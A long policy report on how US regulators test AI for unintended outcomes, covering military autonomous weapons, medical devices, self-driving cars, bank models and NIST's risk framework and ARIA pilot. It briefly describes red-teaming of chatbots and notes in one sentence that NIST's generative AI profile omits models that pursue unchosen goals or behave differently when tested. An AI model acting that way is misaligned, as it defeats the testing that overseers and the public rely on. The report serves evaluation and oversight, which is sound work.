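Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons the department had reviewed or would review, officials declined to answer. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the department to report any waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. Legislators may learn about the exceptions from these reports, but not how well the ordinary reviews work.

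### "Governable" AI and how to test for it

In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They cover all military AI, not just weapons, and the 2023 directive incorporates them. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Reliable" means testing a system within its defined uses throughout its life.

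A governable system does what its designers intended, can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and lets people disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. The off switch is easier to test than detection, because testers can check whether it works fast enough and whether it still works when the enemy jams the radio. A system that has mistaken a Tornado for a missile cannot detect the error without a second source of information, such as a flight plan or another radar. People also have to be willing to use the switch, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted the system when they could have held fire.

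The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, addressed this problem of trust in its final report of March 2021. Its chapter on "justified confidence" borrows the standard that the 2016 White House report had set for developers. The commission recommended that the department test AI systems continuously rather than only at the end of development, build shared test tools and ranges, and set up teams to attack its own AI systems. It also wanted the department to test how people and machines work together and how several AI systems interact, because components that pass separately can fail in combination. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, which it thought could be lawful if they had been properly designed and tested and humans authorised their use.

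The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, founded in 2022, has turned much of this into guidance that divides testing into four parts. Testers first run the model alone on data it has not seen, then connect it to the rest of the system, study how operators use it, and finally try the whole system in realistic missions. A model that recognises tanks in 98% of photographs might pass the first part and fail the third because its operators stop looking at the photographs. The guidance helps programmes plan their tests but doesn't set a general pass mark.

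### Fewer testers and a faster schedule

Much of the directive's testing depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. The director oversees test standards, approves the test plans of major programmes, and decides how much testing a changed weapon needs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

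The services do most of the testing themselves, so halving the office's staff does not halve the number of tests. Many cheap drones are also outside the major programmes whose plans the director must approve. But autonomous weapons need frequent software updates, and since 2023 further testing of new operating states has depended on the director's instructions. The office now has fewer people to identify when this testing is needed.

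On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It treats slow testing and certification as obstacles to remove, and calls for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technologists to "discover, test and scale" new ways of fighting with AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*. Such testing may well reveal unintended behaviour, but its main aim is to find out what works. Hegseth also told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this implied that officials would reassess earlier restraints. The strategy did not cancel Directive 3000.09.

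### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system with AI features from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and, according to press reports, killed about 120 children.

The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

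Palantir's answer and the press reports could both be right. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software might have processed the entry exactly as designed. A test with correct data would not detect this problem. Testers would have to plant outdated entries among good ones and see whether analysts caught them at the pace of a real campaign. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many analysts work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

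Directive 3000.09 might not have required such a test. The 2023 text expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, and software that recommends targets to people may fall outside it even when its errors have the same result as a weapon's. The 2020 principles would still apply, but they have no equivalent to the directive's senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole AI-enabled chain, from sensor data to the decision to strike, as a weapon system.

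### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. It told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to make sure their AI was reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

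The memorandum is more demanding than the 2020 principles on one point. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the older principle of reliability calls for tests within a system's defined uses. But the memorandum's definition of controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, does not specifically mention switching it off. The memorandum never uses the term "unintended engagement".

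A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also provoke such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the department had fielded too soon. He asked what would protect troops from autonomous weapons and from software that recommends targets. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the department had disclosed little about how it applied even the existing directive.

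The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the definitions rather than replacing them. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Trump's memorandum did not suspend the 2023 text, which remains in force until a new version replaces it.

The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, and it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the plan's early milestones include choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and asking Congress for new purchasing powers, but it reports none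 that concern testing.

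## Medical devices, cars and bank models, 2011 to 2026: test evidence asked for by regulators

Companies that make medical devices containing AI usually have to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence about a device before selling it. A company can put a self-driving car on the road without passing a federal driving test, but it has to report certain crashes. Banks need no permission to use most of their models, but their supervisors have encouraged them to keep checking each model for as long as they use it. These arrangements grew out of older law in each field, not OMB's 2020 memorandum on regulating AI or NIST's voluntary risk framework of 2023.

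### Medical devices: evidence before sale

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need the FDA's permission to sell them. The FDA normally wants clinical studies for the riskiest devices. Most AI devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The American Hospital Association notes in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that this route does not require a prospective study, which enrols patients and follows them from then on.

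Many makers therefore test on stored records. The maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, would collect scans not used in training and have radiologists label them. It would then report how many of the bleeds the program found and how many scans without bleeding it wrongly flagged. It should also report results by patient group and scanner type, with enough scans from each to give a meaningful result.

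In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft advice on what device makers should submit to the agency. It covers a device's design, development, deployment and maintenance. The FDA asks makers to explain how they kept training and test data separate, whether the data represent the patients the device will be used on, and how accuracy differs between groups. It also suggests a plan for monitoring performance after release. Appendices cover tests of whether people can use the device correctly and include an example of a "model card", a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs.

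The draft is labeled "nonbinding" and "not for implementation". An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance that the agency will publish if resources permit, and it is unclear whether a final version has appeared. Makers still have good reason to read the draft, because an FDA reviewer can ask for more data and can refuse to clear the device. The statute and the FDA's regulations require makers to get permission to sell their devices, run a quality system, and report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions.

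A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, but developers may want to retrain a model every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's current advice on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). As Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and validate them, and assesses their impact.

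The maker of the bleeding detector might plan to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the retrained model to find at least 92% of bleeds in a test on 500 fresh scans, and at least 90% in each listed patient group. A retrained model that passes can go to hospitals without a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Extending the program to detect tumours is outside the plan and needs a new application.

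The limits are only as reliable as the test used to check them. If a model that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker that tries ten such models has about a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. A good plan therefore also limits how often the maker can try again on the same scans.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls give some idea of how reliable the evidence gathered before sale is. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised through November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year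 of authorisation.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, the lead author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The early timing of the recalls also points more to faults present at launch, which better testing might have caught, than to slow drift.

The study doesn't prove that missing trials caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recall events, so company size or the number of devices in use may explain part of the pattern. The total counts each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault can appear several times. It also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

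A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, supports the link. It covered 903 authorised devices and found that recalls were more likely where information on clinical studies was missing. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated 3.3 times the recall rate of others, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so the data are also consistent with no difference. If the estimate is roughly right, a test on stored scans would miss an important source of problems, because nobody uses the device during such a test.

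### Cars: from self-assessment to crash reports

Federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the safety standards, which cover things like brakes and lights but don't test how well software drives. In September 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, tried to address this omission with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" on 12 topics, including how they validated the system and how the car would behave after a crash. Each company chose its own tests and decided what to reveal. NHTSA did not approve the assessments, and companies could put cars on the road without writing one.

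The crash-reporting order that NHTSA issued in June 2021 is binding. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) reports that it covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA based the order on its power to gather information about crashes and possible defects, as it explains in *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*. A crash must be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the result was serious, for example a death, a trip to hospital or a collision with a pedestrian. Without the 30-second window, a crash might go uncounted because the system handed control back just before impact.

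Under the original order, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 gives them five days to report (Mayer Brown, 2025). They no longer have to report some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage (ASA, *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) or crashes that another company has already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). Dropping duplicate reports probably improves the data, since NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different values. Dropping minor crashes is more doubtful, given the value that the 2016 White House report saw in such data.

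The crash reports do not include how many miles each company's cars drove, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from them alone. They also leave out bad driving that doesn't end in a crash, even though a driverless car that blocks a fire engine for four minutes may do more harm than one that scrapes a bumper. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation urged developers to fix such interference with emergency crews, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

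### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane after some kinds of crash, so it pulled toward the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

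NHTSA's 2017 advice had listed cutting power to the wheels and moving to a safe place as things a car might do after a crash. The Cruise car started to pull over when only cutting power was safe. Pulling over is often sensible, and a self-assessment could have described the feature accurately without revealing this fault.

Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both left out the dragging of the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and separately admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

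In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At a rate of one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such crash by then was about 39%, and at one in 100 million it was about 5%. Either Cruise was unlucky or its estimate of the risk was too low.

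Ordinary road testing would have been a poor way to find the fault. By the 3/n rule, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such a crash to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. A track test with a dummy under the car might have exposed the fault in an afternoon, if someone had thought to run it. Now that the crash has happened, every developer can include that test.

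### Driving rules in late 2026

NHTSA's crash reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes a plan to make it a permanent rule. NHTSA still described the reports as compulsory in paperwork it filed in 2026.

Tests of driving ability are further off. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. OMB's list of planned federal rules includes a notice asking the public how to assess automated driving. NHTSA expects eventually to choose driving skills that companies would have to demonstrate in "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. As with any benchmark, a company could tune its software to pass, so NHTSA would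 also need to vary the situations.

### Banks: checking a model for as long as it is in use

Bank models turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint advice on these models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says that a model can do damage if it contains errors, or if it is sound but people use it for a job it doesn't suit.

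The regulators' remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed. Validators should generally not be the people who built the model or use it, and should have no stake in the result. They should examine its design, monitor it in use, compare its forecasts with what happened, and review it at least once a year.

Suppose a bank makes 20,000 loans to people whom its model gives a 3% chance of default. It should expect about 600 defaults. If 780 borrowers default, the gap is more than seven times what chance would typically produce if defaults were independent. Chance can produce larger gaps in practice because a recession hits many borrowers at once, but the bank still has reason to investigate. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should adjust or rebuild a model whose errors repeatedly exceed set limits, and managers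 should consider restricting a model's use when there is too little data to validate it properly. For example, a bank might not use a model built on data from salaried workers to assess self-employed applicants.

This method can miss unintended effects because the bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly turns away reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood can therefore still have excellent results on the loans it approves. To look for unfair refusals, the bank has to compare groups, but for most loans other than mortgages, federal rules generally bar it from asking applicants their race.

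### The bank guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but gives banks more freedom over how and when to do them. It does not call for an annual review, and it allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

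The old guidance was also advisory, but examiners used it when judging banks. Under the new guidance, failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

Two other changes narrow the range of outcomes a bank is likely to look for. The 2011 text defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", and the 2026 text changed this to "adverse financial consequences". An unfair refusal harms the applicant more than the bank. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring that had an appendix on compliance. In July 2025 the OCC had already told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others. The laws against lending discrimination still apply to banks, but examiners now have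 fewer instructions to look for unintended discrimination.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict, as too "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, but it is unclear whether they have done so. In October 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks.

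The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC (2026) advises judging a system more by the damage it could do and the freedom it has than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Testing is one of the framework's 16 components, and monitoring can cover both average performance and rare events that would cause serious harm.

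Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards. Most of its advice is about what a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner who finds weak testing may also have limited power to make the bank fix it. In August the OCC (2026) issued a final rule on unsafe practices and on the notices that tell banks to fix problems, as part of an effort to focus supervision on the most significant risks. A testing gap that has not yet caused the bank a loss could easily fall below that threshold.

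### Which unintended outcomes each method can catch

| Outcome | Approval before sale | Reporting after harm | Continuing validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | Catches common failures, and rare ones that testers thought of | Catches rare failures once someone is hurt, if the company reports fully | Catches declining accuracy, but can miss a single rare event |
| Unintended effect | Catches worse results for a group if the test has enough of its members | Rarely catches it, because one incident does not show a pattern | Catches it if the user records both the group and the true outcome |
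| Misuse | Catches it only if testers play the attacker | Catches it if the attack causes a reportable event | Catches fraud that shows up as losses |

If a hospital changes its scanner settings a year after buying the bleeding detector, the program may begin to miss small bleeds. The FDA's review is over by then, and a report depends on a doctor realising that the software contributed to a patient's death. The hospital would find the problem sooner if it compared the program's results with final diagnoses every month, but the FDA mostly regulates the maker, which may never see those diagnoses.

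The methods work better together, and medical device regulation comes closest to combining them all. The FDA reviews evidence before sale and receives reports of harm, and a change control plan adds new tests when the model changes. Cars are subject to mandatory reporting and recalls but don't have to pass a driving test before sale. Banks have the strongest tradition of ongoing validation, though the 2026 guidance made it easier to neglect.

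Bank validation is also the least public of the three. NHTSA publishes crash reports and the FDA publishes recalls, so competitors and researchers can learn from another company's failures. A bank usually shares its findings only with its examiners. This is a particular problem when many banks buy the same model from one supplier, which may withhold the code and data, because each bank may have to discover the same fault for itself.

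## 2021 to 2024: the NIST risk framework and the advice around it

The regulators of medical devices, cars and banks each wrote rules for their own field, but many other AI systems, such as a city's chatbot or a company's hiring tool, have no specialised regulator. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI in any field. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, a few weeks late, after 18 months of work with contributions from more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies.

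NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. It says a trustworthy system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. Tests of these qualities can cover all three meanings of "unintended". Reliability and safety tests check for unintended behaviour, fairness tests check for unintended effects, and security tests mostly check for misuse.

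### The four functions

NIST's framework sorts 72 items into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible for what, and "map" covers describing the system and the setting in which people will use it. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results. NIST doesn't intend the items as a checklist, and an organisation may pick the ones that suit it. Six of the items matter most for unintended outcomes.

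| Item | What the organisation should do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | Write down the system's purpose, users and setting, and the assumptions behind them | Without this record, people can argue later about what the system was for |
| Measure 2.3 | Show how the system performs in conditions like those of use | Laboratory results may not carry over |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | A good average can hide a badly served group |
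| Measure 2.13 | Check whether the tests and metrics themselves work | A bad test gives false comfort |
| Measure 3.1 | Keep tracking risks, including ones nobody anticipated | Some failures appear only after release |
| Manage 2.4 | Give someone the means and the duty to switch off a system whose results don't fit its intended use | Finding a fault does not stop it |

NIST acknowledges that metrics can be too simple, that people can game them, and that experts don't yet agree on reliable ways to measure trustworthiness. It therefore advises organisations to also record the risks they cannot or will not measure. It recommends involving assessors who did not build the system, and considering whether a non-AI approach would work.

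### A worked example: a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to tell residents whether they are likely to qualify for help with food, rent or childcare. Under the framework's "govern" function, the city makes the head of its benefits office responsible for the chatbot, gives her the authority to switch it off, and assigns the testing to caseworkers who did not build it.

Under "map", she writes that the chatbot will answer questions in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, but will not decide applications or advise on immigration. She worries most that it will tell an eligible family they don't qualify, because they may never apply and the city would never find out. The city's phone staff get about 6% of such questions wrong. She decides that the chatbot can launch only if it gets at most 5% wrong overall and at most 8% wrong in any one language.

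The "measure" stage starts with 2,000 questions from the city's phone and email records. The caseworkers leave in the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences because residents will type that way. A second AI model grades the answers.

| Language | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 42 | 2.8% |
| Spanish | 300 | 12 | 4.0% |
| Vietnamese | 200 | 26 | 13.0% |
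| All | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% |

The chatbot passes overall but fails in Vietnamese. With only 200 questions, the true error rate in Vietnamese could be from about 9% to 18%, but even the low end is over the limit. The chatbot takes a common Vietnamese word for family to mean "household", so it counts the income of relatives who live elsewhere.

The caseworkers also check the second model's grading by re-marking 100 of the 174 Vietnamese answers it had passed, and they find five more errors. If that sample is typical, the real error rate is about 17%. The city had planned to track quality after launch by counting users' thumbs-up ratings, but drops the idea because people like being told they qualify, even when they don't.

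Under "manage", the head of the office launches the chatbot in English and Spanish, where the combined error rate is 3%, and sends Vietnamese speakers to a staffed phone line. Each week the caseworkers check 200 random conversations in each language. She will switch off the chatbot in a language if 16 or more of its answers are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 4%, chance alone will trigger this rule less than once in 100 weeks. If the rate jumps to 12%, the first weekly check will catch it about 97% of the time.

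In the fourth month the city raises the income limit for rent help, but nobody updates the chatbot's source documents. The next check finds 23 wrong answers in English, and she switches off the English version the same day. Because the city kept logs, her staff can contact the people who got bad advice.

### The 2021 audit framework and the 2022 Blueprint

Two earlier documents cover many of the same topics. GAO published *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* in June 2021 for people who check AI systems from outside. It groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions to ask and evidence to look for under each practice. One practice is to set the range of drift the agency will accept, meaning how far the system's data or results can move from those in the original tests. An auditor of the benefits chatbot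 would ask to see that range. If the city had never set one, the auditor could report this as a failing even if the chatbot had worked well so far.

GAO has used the framework in its own audits. In February 2024 it reported on a tool that the Department of Homeland Security used to find personal information in data about cyber threats. Of the 11 practices GAO checked, the department had fully followed four and partly followed five. It had not followed the other two, which were documenting the sources of the data used to develop the tool and assessing the data's reliability. Without these steps, it is hard to interpret any test of the tool. GAO can't force an agency to fix such gaps, but it reports them to Congress and follows up.

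In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which sets out five protections the public should have from automated systems. The first is that systems should be safe and effective. The blueprint recommends that developers test systems before release in conditions close to those of real use, compare them with the human procedures they would replace, and keep monitoring them. Developers should also be prepared not to release a system. Outsiders should be able to evaluate systems, and the results should be public where possible.

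Under the Blueprint, designers should also protect people from "unintended, yet foreseeable, uses or impacts". One of its examples is a device made for finding lost belongings, which stalkers used to track people. Another is a model that hundreds of hospitals had adopted to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore out staff with false alarms.

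Limiting the duty to what is "foreseeable" is reasonable, since nobody can test for what no one could have predicted. But it also lets a company that never looked for a problem excuse itself by saying it did not foresee it. NIST's item on tracking unanticipated risks partly addresses this after release. The Blueprint had even less force than NIST's framework, as it had no statute behind it and stated that it was not government policy.

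### The 2024 profile for generative AI

NIST published its framework eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Biden's October 2023 order required NIST to write a companion for generative AI, and NIST released the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* on 26 July 2024. A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, this one is meant to help organisations identify the risks specific to generative AI and choose how to deal with them. It covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions.

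Five of the risks are largely about misuse, or about content that someone could misuse: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; false information that spreads widely; and threats to computer security. The other seven can easily arise without anyone intending harm: confabulation (confident false statements), leaks of personal data, harmful bias, copyright and similar problems, environmental damage, people trusting a system too much or growing attached to it, and faults inherited from a supplier's data or components.

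To test for confabulation, NIST suggests checking the sources that a model cites. For privacy, it suggests trying to make the model reveal its training data. For bias, it suggests comparing how well the model works for different groups and sending it prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The city could do this by asking its chatbot the same question on behalf of a Mr Nguyen and a Mr Miller. NIST also warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow tests. For example, a model that passes a law exam may still give tenants bad advice, because tenants rarely phrase their problems like exam questions.

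None of the 12 headings is about a model that pursues a goal its developers did not choose or that behaves differently when it detects a test, so a company could work through the whole list without looking for either problem.

### Why there is no pass mark

The city in the example chose a limit of 8%. Another city could choose 20%, document the choice, launch the same chatbot in all three languages, and follow the framework just as closely. Nobody checks whether an organisation that claims to use the framework does so.

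NIST declined to set limits on risk because the acceptable level depends on the use. An 8% error rate hardly matters in film recommendations but would be terrible in drug doses. NIST says organisations should follow the limits their industry already has and define reasonable ones where none exist. It also points out that trying to remove all risk can waste resources. The framework is voluntary, as Congress had asked.

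These are good reasons not to set one number for all AI, but weaker reasons to let each organisation keep its number private. If the second city had to publish its 20% limit and its results by language, Vietnamese-speaking residents could at least object. NIST comes closest to a firm rule when it says that, if severe harm is happening or catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should safely stop developing and using the system until it can control the risks well enough. But the organisation decides whether its own system has reached that point, often with money at stake. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give anyone the right incentives.

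Other bodies have added some of the legal force the framework lacks. OMB issued binding rules for federal agencies' own AI, and buyers can write the framework into contracts. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a possible defence in some cases if they substantially comply with the latest version of the generative AI profile or a similar framework. NIST planned to study whether its framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. It is unclear whether that study was done, and without one the framework's popularity is not evidence that it works.

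### ARIA: three ways to test the same application

A pass mark would also require a trustworthy measure. Earlier NIST evaluations had focused on accuracy, bias or particular technical abilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In 2024 NIST began the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to observe what happens when people use AI applications under controlled conditions. Five organisations submitted seven generative AI applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025).

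Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks. In "TV Spoilers", it had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. In "Meal Planner", it had to respect a user's diet, a stand-in for avoiding problems with personalisation such as harmful bias. In "Pathfinder", it had to give correct travel information, a stand-in for avoiding confident falsehoods.

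NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent fixed sets of prompts. In one set, NIST told the chatbot that the user had seen the sitcom *Friends* only up to episode 22 of season 4, then asked about Monica's love interests. A full answer would reveal that she gets together with Chandler just after that point. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by giving driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or a meal, then filled in a questionnaire.

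Seven annotators assessed 508 of the resulting conversations. They counted a violation if the chatbot released something forbidden or withheld something allowed, so an application could not do well by refusing every request. NIST (2025) reports 267 calibrated judgments, of which 49 (18%) found a violation. Among the uncalibrated judgments, 185 of the 630 definite answers (29%) found a violation, and in another 111 the annotator could not tell. Neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary use, partly because the conversations include deliberate attacks. The 111 unclear cases suggest that even people who can read the full conversation may struggle to recognise a failure.

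NIST combined the judgments and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published three examples and warned that comparing one application with another is not meaningful.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
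| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. An average would have hidden application C's poor result on the fixed prompts, which included requests for meals suitable for people with coeliac disease or a nut allergy. Applications A and B looked safest on the fixed prompts but C looked safest in the field test, so either result alone could have misled a buyer.

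Users also did not always agree with the annotators. In the field test of the meal planner, the risk score was 2.03 based on users' questionnaires and 3.56 based on annotators' labels. For TV Spoilers, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58. Users may miss an unsuitable ingredient, and annotators may not know which plot twist a particular viewer cared about.

The pilot is thin evidence about AI systems in general. NIST is still working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final scores, so some of these gaps may be noise. The field testers were imagining a need more than acting on one, since their instructions began with "Suppose you want to". The stand-ins are also doubtful. A leaked sitcom spoiler is weak evidence that a chatbot would explain how to make a weapon, because developers train chatbots hard not to do that, and few put the same effort into preventing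 spoilers. The pilot is more useful for showing that the three levels of testing can produce different results for the same product.

### The revision since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. In a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST repeats the instruction and says a revised version is in progress.

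The effect on testing depends on how broadly NIST reads this. The clearest target is a group of "govern" items on workforce diversity, one of which recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. If NIST dropped it, some organisations could lose a useful check. A Vietnamese-speaking caseworker, for example, might have spotted the "household" error before the formal test. The framework also has an item on the environmental impact of training AI models, though it does not mention climate change. Misinformation appears mainly in the generative AI profile. The item on testing for fairness and bias uses none of the listed terms, so NIST could keep it unchanged, but the framework's explanation of fairness refers to equity.

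In March, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as upcoming work. Its website still offers version 1.0, with a notice that a revision is under way, and NIST plans to hold a formal review no later than 2028. Meanwhile, it has kept building on version 1.0, and on 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. ARIA has also continued, and on 18 September NIST published a manual for organisations that want to plan similar evaluations.

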